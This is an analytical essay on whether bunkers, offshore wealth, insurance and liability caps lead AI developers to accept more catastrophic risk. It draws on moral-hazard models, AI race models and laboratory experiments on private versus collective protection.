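# Do private hedges against catastrophe make AI developers take more risk?

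## What counts as a private hedge, and what distortion would mean

A private hedge is anything that reduces a decision-maker's own loss in a disaster without making the disaster less likely. Examples include a fortune kept outside one's company, a bunker, a second passport, and an insurance policy that covers legal fees. Some people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies have hedges like these, and some of them also warn that their products could cause enormous harm.

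Many outsiders share the worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, they estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale.

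Nobody appears to have directly measured whether believing they are protected leads AI developers to accept more danger on everyone else's behalf. But people have accused rich technologists in general of this for years.

### Rushkoff's claim

The best-known accuser is Douglas Rushkoff, an American media theorist. In *Survival of the Richest*, Rushkoff (2018) described a paid trip to a luxury resort the year before. He expected to lecture to investment bankers but instead met five very rich men from the hedge-fund world. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would fare better in the climate crisis. One of them, the head of a brokerage house, had nearly finished an underground bunker system and asked how to keep control of his guards after "the Event", the group's name for the environmental collapse, unrest, nuclear explosion, virus, or hack that brings society down. The men spent the rest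 of the hour on this problem and considered combination locks on the food supply, disciplinary collars, and robots.

Rushkoff (2022), in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, retold the story and drew a sharper moral. He thought the men were trying to work out whether they could earn enough money to insulate themselves from the world they were creating by earning it. He calls this the insulation equation and compares it to a car that goes fast enough to escape its own exhaust.

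This is thin evidence about AI developers. It is one man's account of five unnamed people, whom he places in hedge funds and, in the later version, tech investing, not in AI companies. AI is hardly among their fears. In the 2018 version, it comes up as a source of robot guards and as something that might house the mind of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

The sources also make different claims about how hedges and harm are related. In the 2018 essay, Rushkoff says that harm leads to hedges, because people ignore the damage, it gets worse, and they withdraw further and plan more escapes. That could be true even if no bunker made anyone careless. WBUR (2022), a Boston radio station, opened a programme about his book by saying that most of these men are wishing for the apocalypse, "something that at this point they're ready to bring on". If they want the disaster, they have no reason to prevent it,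 with or without a bunker. Baxter's claim in *Apocalypse now?*, a feature on the people who build the bunkers, is the one worth testing, because it is about how a hedge changes its owner's behaviour. Baxter says that the more the very rich spend on private fortresses, the less incentive they have to strengthen public resilience.

### Financial, physical and legal hedges

Financial hedges are wealth held outside the company. If an AI firm collapses after an accident, a founder who has sold half their shares to buy bonds and farmland still has those assets, while a founder who owns only shares in the firm loses everything. This works as long as markets and banks also survive the accident. The men at Rushkoff's table recognized this limit when they asked how to pay guards once money was worthless.

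Physical hedges are shelters, remote land and second passports. Baxter gives prices from $20,000 for a small bomb shelter built by the Texas firm Atlas Survival Shelters to $3 million for an apartment in a converted Kansas missile silo. Some of the Atlas bunkers can filter air for 30 days. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) collects reports of such shelters, land and a New Zealand passport held by technology leaders, some of them in AI.

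Legal hedges limit what a person or company has to pay. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. An indemnity is a promise by someone else, usually the company, to cover an executive's legal costs and damages. Insurance covers similar costs in exchange for a premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to respond to most or all of the AI harms seen so far. Insurers are also adding exclusions as losses mount, the paper reports, so a legal hedge can shrink without any action by its holder.

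The legal hedge is sometimes a statutory cap on liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear power industry's liability for radiation damage to the maximum insurance available to it. This gets money to victims quickly but does not reduce the size of the accident.

How useful a hedge is depends on the disaster. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cost $100 billion and killed nobody, the legal cover would matter a great deal and the bunker wouldn't help. In a severe pandemic, the bunker would matter more than the legal cover.

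### A wall round one house, a dam for the village

A village at risk of flooding can illustrate the terms economists use. Say there are 100 houses below a millpond. The mill owner lives in one of them and decides how well to maintain the dam. Each year there is a 1-in-100 chance that the old dam bursts and does $200,000 of damage to every house. This is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss.

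The owner could pay for a new dam that never bursts. That is prevention: spending that makes the disaster itself less likely. Economists call it self-protection. Or she could build a flood wall round her own house, which is self-insurance: spending that makes one's own loss smaller if the disaster happens. The flood stays exactly as likely as before. (The terms are a nuisance. Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, a survey of the economics, use "prevention" for both the dam and the wall.)

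Suppose she cares only about her own house and goes by average losses. Without a wall, she loses an average of $2,000 a year (1% of $200,000), so she will pay for any dam that costs less than that per year. If she builds a wall that cuts the damage to her house to $20,000, her average loss drops to $200 a year, so she will pay at most $200 a year for a dam. She would have paid for a dam costing $1,500 a year before she built the wall, but now she won't, so the village goes without it. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone or something else will bear part of the loss.

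But suppose the dam costs $5,000 a year. Then she won't build it whether or not she has the wall. That is still a terrible decision, because the village as a whole loses about $200,000 a year on average without the dam. The cause is not the wall but an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides.

In this village, the wall changes the decision only if the dam costs between $200 and $2,000 a year. The externality leads to the wrong decision over a much wider range, from $2,000 to about $200,000, because one house is being compared with a hundred. I kept the village small to make the arithmetic easy, but for an AI developer the comparison is between one person and everyone.

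Some projects are part wall and part dam. JC Cole, whom Rushkoff met, was offering investors a $3 million stake in fortified farms near New York. Investors would get a guarded place to sit out a collapse and a share in a network of local farms meant to make a collapse less likely. When Rushkoff wrote about him, Cole had found no investors.

### The benchmark

A hedge distorts a choice if the same person, with the same beliefs about the danger and the same gains from going ahead, would have taken more care without it. In the village example, hedging distorts the choice about the $1,500 dam but not the $5,000 one.

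Writers on AI often use "moral hazard" for both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses "classic moral hazard" for a situation where harms fall on users and the wider community while competition discourages developers from taking precautions. By the benchmark, that is the $5,000 dam, which can be very bad even without a private hedge. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally more capable than people. In the model, rational developers don't need a private hedge to deploy early, even when the gamble has negative value. As the catastrophic risk grows, so does the gap between the point where they would deploy and the point where society would want them to.

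Distortion is hard to observe because no one can watch the same executive decide once with the hedge and once without it. Lane and Phillips (2002) faced this problem in *Moral Hazard* when they asked whether rescue loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) make borrowers and lenders reckless, since it is hard to know what would have happened without the rescue. A popular textbook case has the same problem. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, notes that some experts blame BP's decision to drill the Deepwater Horizon well on a 1990 law that limited damages from a spill to $75 million. They may be right, but the account doesn't show what BP would have done without the cap.

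Comparing people who have hedges with people who don't can't isolate the effect of the hedge, because the two groups differed to begin with. Einav and Finkelstein (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, point out that people with generous cover may be sicker and so would spend more on care anyway. The bias can also run the other way, because cautious people may both buy more protection and take more care, which economists call advantageous selection. A nervous mill owner, for example, might build both the wall and the dam. Similarly, an AI executive with a bunker could be more frightened than others in the industry, and more careful.

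Random assignment avoids this problem. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 75,000 people signed up and the state drew roughly 30,000 names. Winning raised the chance of having insurance by about 25 percentage points, and Einav and Finkelstein report that the coverage increased spending on healthcare. Because the winners were picked at random, their prior health could not explain the increase. Researchers won't be able to run a similar experiment on AI executives, because no one will assign them bunkers at random.

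Healthcare spending is also only indirectly related to the behaviour at issue here. The closer match is what health economists call ex ante moral hazard, where insured people do less to stay well, for example by smoking more or exercising less. Researchers have studied this little. Einav and Finkelstein suggest this is because the bill is probably not the worst part of being ill, but they cite one study from Mexico that found some decline in flu shots and mammograms among people newly offered insurance.

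By the same reasoning, if money is not the main thing a person stands to lose, protecting that money should not make them much less cautious. I therefore expect financial and legal hedges to reduce caution mainly about expensive accidents that executives expect to survive. Reducing their fear of dying would take a shelter, or at least belief in one.

A distorted decision may not be a worse one. Lane and Phillips observe that IMF lending is supposed to give countries some confidence, so a little extra risk-taking is partly intended. They care about how much extra risk countries take and whether it outweighs the benefit. Limited liability has a similar defence, since few people would fund an uncertain venture if they could lose their homes. The defence is weaker for AI, because a developer who already ignores most of society's loss probably takes too much risk even without a hedge.

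### Four links

For private hedges to make AI more dangerous in the way the accusation implies, four things all have to be true:

1. The hedge exists.
2. Its holder believes it would work in an AI disaster.
3. That belief makes the holder take less care.
4. The reduced care changes what the company does.

The belief link depends on perceived insurability, meaning how far a person believes their own hedges would protect them, whether or not they would. Rushkoff thinks bunkers are hopeless, and in Current Affairs' *The Apocalyptic Delusions of the Silicon Valley Elite* (2023) he expects them to last only weeks or months. He also supposed that the five men must have known the limitations. If they did, they owned hedges they didn't believe in, and the chain breaks at this link. Some buyers may not be thinking much about survival. One safe-room builder told Baxter that his product is a bit like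 a luxury sports car or an expensive watch.

People can also overestimate their hedges. Rushkoff told Baxter that the tech billionaires are increasingly sure they will upload their minds to the cloud. No one sells such a service, but an executive who was counting on one might still worry less about a catastrophe.

Whether someone sees a shelter as a hedge also depends heavily on which disaster they have in mind. Shelters make sense against a catastrophe with very large losses that some people, especially protected ones, could survive. Someone who expects AI to kill either everyone or no one would have no reason to think a shelter or any other physical hedge could protect them.

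The last link can fail even if the other three hold, because a board, a safety team or a legal department can still restrain a chief executive who has stopped worrying. It also fails if a rival's launch would have forced the release however cautious the chief executive was.

Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this chain. Public records about AI leaders, along with company and insurance documents, can show which hedges exist and hint at whether their owners trust them. Economic theory predicts when a protected person should take less care, and laboratory experiments test whether people do. Studies of insured households test the same step outside the laboratory, where selection is a constant concern. Studies of changes in liability law and of insured executives can show what companies did afterward, though most of those companies were not building AI.

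## What economic theory predicts

An AI company has more options than the mill owner, who could only build the dam or not. It can test a model for another month, hire more security staff, or release to fewer customers at first. Each step costs the company money and makes a disaster a little less likely. Economists' standard way of modelling such choices gives a rough idea of how much a private hedge could affect them.

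### How much care a founder buys

Suppose a founder spends an amount x on care. Without any care, the chance of a disaster is p0. Each further unit of spending removes the same proportion of whatever chance is left, so

p(x) = p0 · exp(−x/s)

Here exp is the exponential function and s measures how expensive safety is. Each additional s spent on safety cuts the remaining chance by about 63%.

If the disaster happens, the founder personally loses B. This covers whatever the founder would mind losing, including money, reputation and life, converted into the same units as the cost of care. A founder who goes by average losses and ignores everyone else's will choose the x that minimizes

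x + p(x) · B

It pays to add care as long as one more unit of spending saves more than one unit of expected loss. The saving is p(x) · B/s, which shrinks as the chance falls. The founder stops when the saving equals the cost, which happens at

p(x) = s/B

So the founder accepts a chance of disaster of s/B, whatever the starting danger p0. A founder with a more dangerous product spends more on care but ends up at the same chance of disaster. But a founder with so little to lose that s/B is above p0 takes no care.

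Suppose p0 is 20%, s is 1, and a disaster would cost the founder 100 and society 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real company. If one unit were $100 million, the founder would lose $10 billion and society $1 trillion.

| Whose loss counts | B | Spending on care | Accepted chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of society's | 10,000 | 7.6 | 0.01% |
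| The founder's, with no hedge | 100 | 3.0 | 1% |
| The founder's, with a hedge covering half | 50 | 2.3 | 2% |
| The founder's, with a hedge covering 90% | 10 | 0.7 | 10% |
| The founder's, with a hedge covering 95% or more | 5 or less | 0 | 20% |

A hedge that covers a share h of a developer's loss from a catastrophe multiplies the chance of catastrophe the developer will accept by 1/(1 − h), so the last part of the cover adds much more risk than the first. A developer who would accept a 1% chance with no hedge would accept 2% with half the loss covered and 10% with 90% covered.

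The founder's own average loss is one unit in every case (1% of 100, 2% of 50 and 10% of 10). The founder's entire benefit from the hedge is lower spending on care.

These results depend on how the chance of catastrophe falls as the company takes more care. If returns to care diminish sooner, for example if the chance falls as p0/(1 + x/s), a hedge that covers half the loss raises the accepted chance by about 40% instead of doubling it, and a 90% hedge roughly triples it. If nothing the company does affects the danger, a hedge can't make it worse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suspects that spending on AI's rarest and worst risks soon stops responding to the stakes. Trout doubts that making developers liable for much more than $200 billion would make them more careful, and expects that they would scale back their activity instead.

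### The hedge against the externality

In the table, the externality alone leads a founder without a hedge to accept a chance of disaster 100 times higher than society would want. A hedge that covers half the founder's loss doubles that chance. The externality reduces spending on care by 4.6 units, and the hedge reduces it by another 0.7.

The half-hedged founder accepts a 2% chance of catastrophe. Removing the hedge lowers this to 1%, which is still 100 times the level society would want. If the founder instead keeps the hedge but is liable for everyone else's loss, B is 9,950 and the accepted chance falls to 0.01005%, almost exactly the level society would want. In this example, the hedge is harmful almost entirely because of the externality.

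The hedge can still do a lot of harm. When it raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the founder saves 0.7 units on care and everyone else loses an extra 99 units on average, about as much as they lost from the externality alone. The externality has already left the founder taking so little care that small further cuts greatly increase other people's losses.

A little concern for others changes these numbers a lot. Suppose the founder counts other people's losses at 1% of their true size. This adds 99 to B, which no bunker can remove. The founder then accepts a 0.5% risk without a hedge and a 0.9% risk with a 90% hedge, while a completely selfish founder with the same hedge would accept 10%. The largest effects in the table therefore require a founder who has a very good hedge and barely cares about anyone else.

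Perceived insurability affects how much risk a founder takes more than the hedge's actual quality does. The founder chooses x before any disaster, so the B in the calculation is the loss they expect to suffer if one happens. If they trust a bunker to cover 90% of that loss, they accept a 10% chance of disaster, even if the bunker turns out to be useless. In that case, their care and average losses total 10.7 units, when they could have been 4. A founder who has an excellent bunker but doesn't trust it still accepts only a 1% chance.

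### Extinction

The obvious objection is that a bunker is useless if AI kills everyone. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody makes this argument about billionaires' shelters, which depend on stored supplies, outside manufacturing and human staff, and only make sense if there is a habitable world to return to. The essay speculates about what a hostile AI would do, but the objection doesn't depend on those details.

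The model can include losses that a hedge doesn't cover. Suppose that 80 of the founder's 100 units of loss come from extinction and 20 from disasters that a protected person could survive. A hedge that covers 90% of the survivable part leaves 80 + 2 = 82 units, so the founder accepts a 1/82 chance of catastrophe, or about 1.2%, compared with 1% without the hedge. This is an increase of about a fifth. If the hedge covered 90% of the loss from extinction as well, the founder would accept ten times the original risk.

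The objection is therefore strong when the founder mainly fears extinction and weaker otherwise. If extinction makes up half of the expected loss, the same hedge raises the chance of catastrophe the founder will accept to 1.8%. If it makes up a fifth, the hedge raises that chance to 3.6%. An executive who mostly expects cyberattacks or an engineered pandemic with survivors is much closer to the selfish founder in the table than one who expects everyone to die.

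The objection is incomplete even for someone who fears extinction most, because its calculation assumes that the same care reduces both kinds of disaster. Some safety work addresses only one. Better screening of customers, for example, might prevent a cyberattack but do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. A founder with a good hedge could keep paying for work that reduces the risk of extinction and cut the rest.

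The objection also applies only if the founder believes it. A. Nobody concedes that billionaires may fool themselves into thinking they could outwit a superintelligent AI. A founder who thinks so will act as if they could survive human extinction.

Cook and Graham pointed out in the 1970s that economists had a theory of insurance and protection for goods that people can replace in a market, but still lacked one for unique things. A founder's life is unique in this sense because an insurance payout can't replace it as it could a house.

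### Does great wealth make people cautious?

A very rich person has more to lose, and might also have less to gain, because another billion dollars would hardly change their life. The economist Charles Jones has studied a version of this question for society as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student thesis that borrows from Jones's models, describes it this way: if AI makes people richer but carries some risk, how rich would they have to become before they stopped using it?

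The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. Suppose a gamble multiplies a person's wealth by ten if it succeeds and kills them if it fails. They should accept it if the chance of surviving, multiplied by the value of the richer life, is at least the value of their life now.

Suppose first that each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing. Someone with 100 times the wealth that makes life barely worth living would accept up to a one-in-three chance of death in exchange for a tenfold increase in wealth. Someone with a million times that wealth would still accept a chance of about 14%. People therefore become more cautious as they get richer, but only slowly.

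Now suppose there is a limit to how good money can make a life, and each tenfold increase closes 90% of the remaining distance to it. For a tenfold increase, the person with 100 times the minimum would accept a 0.9% chance of death, and the person with a million times the minimum would accept about one in a million. If billionaires are like this, they would accept almost no risk of death for more money.

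But AI might offer them more than money. Some people hope that it will cure diseases or slow ageing, and extra years don't lose their value in the way that extra dollars do. Say someone expects 40 more years of life, and success would make it 50. Even if they have no use for another dollar, they would accept up to a 20% chance of death, because 80% of 50 is 40. If success would give them 80 years, they would accept 50%. (These figures treat a year in the distant future as being as good as next year. People who discount the future would accept less.)

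So hopes of a longer life can undo the caution that comes with wealth, and they also make a shelter matter more. Suppose the person who hopes for ten extra years believes a bunker gives them a 50% chance of surviving a disaster and living out the original 40 years. They would then accept a 33% chance of disaster instead of 20%. The bunker hardly matters to someone who only wants money and already has plenty, because they wouldn't have taken the gamble anyway.

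These calculations describe one person deciding for themselves. Jones has also modelled a planner who decides for everyone and, according to the thesis, found that a society facing an existential risk of around 1% should spend around 2% of its GDP on reducing it. An executive who is happy with their own gamble has no reason to choose that level of spending.

### When insurance makes people more careful

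The hedge discussed so far is something like a bunker, which stays the same however recklessly its owner behaves. An insurance policy can vary with the policyholder's behavior, because the insurer has a reason to care how much risk the policyholder takes.

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the theory in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). According to *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001), they showed that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people with more of one want less of the other. Market insurance and prevention, however, can be complements, meaning that buying insurance can lead people to take more care.

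Insurance need not make the founder take more risk. Suppose an insurer covers half of the 100-unit loss and charges a premium equal to its average payout. If the insurer can observe the founder's care, it charges p(x) · 50. The founder also bears an expected uninsured loss of p(x) · 50. The total is p(x) · 100, the same as without insurance, so the founder still accepts a 1% chance of the loss. If the insurer can't observe care, the founder can take less care without paying a higher premium, and accepts a 2% chance.

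An insurer can charge a developer more for skipping safety tests, but the prices of bunkers, farmland, bonds and second passports don't depend on how carefully their owner behaves. By this reasoning, these hedges, which get the most press, should reduce caution more than a well-designed insurance policy would.

Insured executives may not spend less on bunkers. Ehrlich and Becker treated market insurance and self-insurance, such as a bunker, as substitutes, but Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, note that they assumed an accident with only one possible loss. The conclusion can change when losses vary and insurers charge a large markup.

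Legal liability has a similar problem when people can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who minimize the cost of care plus the expected loss, as the founder does here. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses. The utility is judgment-proof, meaning it could cause more harm than it can pay for.

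Shavell found that under strict liability, where injurers pay for harm even if they weren't careless, people with very few assets take no care, and care then rises with assets. This complicates the idea of wealth as a hedge, because money makes a founder more careful if a court can take it, but less careful if the founder has moved it out of the company and limited liability protects it.

Under a negligence rule, by contrast, the injurer pays only if their care fell short of a required standard, so meeting the standard removes the liability. Shavell showed that this can produce the right amount of care even when the injurer could not pay for all the harm. In the founder's example, the standard would be 7.6 units of care. A founder with 100 units of assets would rather be negligent, at a total cost of 4, than meet the standard. A founder would need assets worth about 37% of society's loss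 to choose to meet it, which is about $370 billion for a trillion-dollar disaster.

Insurance could fill the gap, but judgment-proof people don't want much of it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell found that risk-averse injurers with enough assets buy full cover and take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their care. If insurers can't, these injurers buy partial cover and generally take too little care.

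### Why hedge owners may look careful

Advantageous selection, in which more cautious people are the ones who buy a hedge, can hide the harm the hedge does. Suppose a frightened founder puts their own loss from a disaster at 400 and would accept a 0.25% chance of one. They then buy a bunker that halves the loss to 200, and accept a 0.5% chance. A more relaxed founder puts the loss at 100, buys nothing and accepts a 1% chance. Anyone comparing the two would find that the founder with the bunker runs the safer company, even though the bunker doubled the risk that founder accepts.

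de Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, built a model in which people who tolerate risk take few precautions and are also reluctant to insure. Researchers have since observed the pattern in some real insurance markets. In the model, cautious customers keep premiums low, which tempts some of the reckless ones to buy cover after all. A tax on insurance would drive the reckless customers out again and could leave everyone better off.

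That last step doesn't carry over to bunkers, since the builder charges the same however risky the other customers are. But the basic sorting could be just as strong, and optimism would add to it. *When Effort Rimes with Advantageous Selection*, a paper on life insurance, reports de Meza and Webb's point that high-risk people tend to think a loss is improbable and so buy less insurance. An AI executive who dismisses the risk of catastrophe has no reason to own a bunker or to spend much on safety.

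### Racing without a hedge

The founder in these examples had no competitors. Rivalry can produce far too much risk even when nobody has any protection at all.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If a disaster happens, every team gets zero. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster therefore affects all the teams equally, so no team in the model has a hedge.

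Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, and the other team winning safely is worth 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 1, the rival could win by choosing just under 0.7, for an expected payoff of almost 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it would get for coming second. The leader therefore has to cut safety until the rival gains nothing by overtaking. That happens at 0.6, where the rival would have to drop to 0.3 to win and would get 0.3 whether it overtook or stayed behind. The chance of disaster is then 40%.

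Disaster becomes more likely when the teams hate losing more. If they place no value on the other team's victory, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. *Racing to the precipice* found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this last finding. Teams that discover they are far apart may compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut corners.

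Hedges further increase the risk of disaster in the two-team example. Suppose second place is again worth 0.5, but both teams have hedges that leave them with 0.25 after a disaster instead of zero. Overtaking is more tempting because failure hurts less, so the leader has to reduce its safety from 0.6 to 0.45. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 55%, though most of that risk still comes from the race.

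In a different model, a hedge has no effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. The developer suffers the same loss whichever AI ruins the world, so the loss cancels out of the comparison, however large it is, and the decision depends only on the prize for being first. A bunker that halves the loss halves it in both cases, so it doesn't change the decision.

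Legal liability doesn't cancel, because only the developer who caused the disaster has to pay. The same paper finds that private liability equal to the two players' combined loss would stop developers from deploying when the gamble has negative value. An indemnity or insurance policy covering this liability could therefore lead them to deploy in such cases again, even though a bunker would not.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how dangerous each side's victory would be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team overtakes its rival by cutting its own safety, so its victory is more dangerous than the rival's. The cancellation in the other model requires both victories to be equally dangerous. A developer may instead believe that its own AI is the safer one. Fear of a disaster then gives it a reason to race, and a good hedge would weaken that reason.

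Rivalry doesn't always lead to a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance at every moment while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that chance is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies. When it is intermediate, the firms may race or hold back. When it is high, holding back is the only such outcome, because a firm that pauses can count on its rival to hold back too, for fear of disaster.

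In this setting, if a hedge let owners keep part of their income after a disaster, they would respond to a high danger as though it were lower, and two firms that would otherwise have held back might race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would instead find it easier to hold back if they took any account of society's losses. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their progress.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. Two rivals push the technology at least as far as a single firm would. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue forever, in which case disaster is certain. In this model, too, the disaster wipes out both firms' profits.

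Competition also weakens the extinction objection. If a founder thinks a rival will cause extinction anyway, avoiding that loss is no longer a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, this removes 80 of the 100 units of loss and leaves the 20 from survivable disasters. Without a hedge, the founder would accept a 5% chance of a survivable disaster. A hedge covering 90% of the remaining loss would leave only 2 units, and the founder would take no care at all.

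### Incentives and beliefs

A hedge can make a founder less careful in two ways. In the incentive route, the founder sees the danger as clearly as before but has less to lose from it. In the belief route, the founder comes to think the danger is smaller than it is.

Hedging and underestimating the danger can look identical from outside. In the model, care depends on the starting danger, p0, multiplied by the founder's loss. A founder with no hedge who thinks p0 is 2% when it is really 20% spends 0.7 units on care. They believe this leaves a 1% chance of disaster, but the true chance is 10%. A founder with accurate beliefs and a 90% hedge spends the same amount on care and leaves the same 10% chance of disaster.

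A hedge could cause such a mistake through inattention, without any self-deception. Understanding a safety report takes time, so someone with 10 units at stake has less reason to read it than someone with 100.

It is harder to predict how a private hedge affects motivated reasoning, which means believing something because it is comfortable or profitable. A founder who feels safe might find it easy to dismiss warnings. But a founder with no escape has a stronger motive to deny the danger, because admitting it would be frightening, and a bunker might make the danger easier to face. Paying for a bunker also keeps the founder thinking about disasters.

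Even without hedges, competition can favor AI developers that underestimate the risks. A company that sees less danger spends less on precautions and gets ahead of its competitors. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that underestimate the risks most, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. Trout expects the underestimation to be substantial because the risks are so large and uncertain.

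Poor coordination can have a similar effect. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year. It can build dikes, or it can store food in dry years for use in wet ones. With six-foot dikes it floods every six years, so it has five dry years to save for each flood, and the food reserve becomes much cheaper to maintain. But if one office runs the reserve and another builds the dikes, neither may notice that dikes make the reserve cheaper. Once the reserve fully makes up for a flood, dikes appear to achieve nothing, and the island builds none.

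Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. The island bears all of its own losses, so it isn't trying to shift them onto anyone else. Something similar could happen to an executive if personal advisers arrange the bunker, the company sets the safety budget, and nobody considers the two together.

Making a founder pay more after a disaster works well when a hedge changes only the founder's incentives, because the founder still judges the probability of disaster accurately. A founder who thinks a disaster is a tenth as likely as it really is would need ten times as much at stake to take the same care. For that founder, better evidence about the danger might achieve more than a larger penalty.

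Researchers should measure people's estimates of the danger as well as their choices, because choices alone don't show whether a hedge worked through incentives or beliefs. If it worked through incentives, people choose differently but give the same estimate as they would without the hedge, whereas if it worked through beliefs, they give a lower one.

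## Laboratory experiments on private protection against a shared danger

Laboratory experiments can reproduce private hedges on a small scale. Experimenters create a danger that threatens a small group's money, let some people protect themselves, and observe what happens to everyone else. The stakes are low, since average earnings in the experiments below range from about £5 to €38 a person and players can lose only money the experimenters provided. But because the experimenters decide who can get protection and at what price, they can tell whether protection changes behaviour.

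### Four players and a flood

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, illustrate their game with a village like the mill owner's, except that all the villagers can share the cost of the dam. In the laboratory, 160 participants at Leiden University played in groups of four. In each of 10 rounds, each player received 10 points, which they could put into a group pool, put into a private pool, or keep. If the group pool reached 160 points by the end, all four players kept whatever they had left. A player whose private pool reached its own target also kept what they had left, whatever happened to the others. Anyone without either kind of protection lost everything.

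If the players split the group target equally, each pays 40 points and keeps 60. The private target varied between 80 and 40 points. When it was 80, twice an equal share of the group target, 80% of players solved the problem together, but when it was 40, 99% solved it alone.

Four private solutions at 40 points each cost the same as one group solution, so the group loses nothing by splitting up, and the 99% figure is less worrying than it sounds. The waste was greatest at intermediate prices. On average, groups chose the group solution only when the private one cost more than about 1.7 times a fair share. At a private price of 60, for example, four people who each buy the private solution spend 240 points in total, when the group solution would have cost them 160.

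Participants who spent more on private protection were no more selfish than the others. Gross and De Dreu used a separate task to measure how much each participant would give up to help a stranger. More generous people put slightly more into the group pool, but generosity did not correlate with spending on private protection. The group pool could fail if others contributed too little, a risk the private pool didn't carry, so some players may have bought protection because they didn't trust the group. An AI executive might buy a bunker for the same reason, if they believe governments and rival companies will never control the danger.

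In a second experiment, players could fine each other after every round. A fine took one point from the player who imposed it and three from the target. Fines often make people cooperate in games without a private option. Here they made the group solution somewhat more common but left groups poorer overall. Generous contributors mostly fined the players who were saving themselves, and those players fined them back. The fines didn't reduce free riding.

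### Taking the private option away

These players could always buy protection, so we can't tell from their choices what they would have done without it. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) added that comparison in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*. Fifty groups of four played a similar game with a group target of 180 units and an average of 90 units per player. In some blocks of rounds nobody could buy private protection, and 78% of groups reached the common target. In other blocks protection cost between 45 and 75 units, and groups reached the common target less often as the price fell. At 45 units, none of the groups with equal resources reached it, and 93% of their members saved themselves.

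The same groups played with and without the private option, so this is good evidence that private protection can cause people to stop paying for a common defence. That isn't always a bad outcome. When private protection cost 45, its price again equalled a fair share of the group target, so the players who bought it wasted nothing.

In half the groups, two players had 120 units each and the other two had 60. When protection cost 75 or 65, only the richer pair could afford it. This is the closest any of these games comes to a world where a few people own bunkers. The richer players often contributed nothing to the group pool. The poorer ones contributed a larger share of their money than anyone else and ran the highest risk of losing everything. When the poorer players cooperated less, the richer ones tended to withdraw and save themselves, and the poorer players then gave more. Gross and colleagues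 suggest that the richer players were partly using their protection to put pressure on the others.

Still, some richer players kept paying for a dam they didn't need. Even at a price of 45, 26% of the unequal groups reached the common target. The richer players' contributions depended heavily on character, and those who showed less concern for strangers in a separate task contributed less. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a small amount of concern for others removes much of a hedge's effect.

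### The game in 34 countries

*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest version, with 7,504 students. Each group had two rich players with 120 units each and two poor players with 80 each. Private protection cost each player 60 units, and the common solution cost the group 160. A group would keep 240 of its 400 units if it paid only for the common solution, but 160 if all four players bought only private protection.

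On average, groups kept 86.2 units, and only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240. Most groups (61%) reached the common target, but in about 80% of those, at least one player lost money by also buying private protection, which turned out to be unnecessary. The other groups lost money because they failed to protect everyone.

Rich players bought private protection more often than poor players in every country, and the overall rates were 62.1% and 32.0%. Rich players gave 31.3% of their wealth to the common solution, although participants had said before the game that 42.7% would be a fair contribution from a rich player. Poor players gave 39.8% of their wealth, which was slightly less than the rich gave in absolute terms (31.8 units against 37.6). At the end, 15.7% of poor players had no protection of either kind, compared with 6.4% of rich players.

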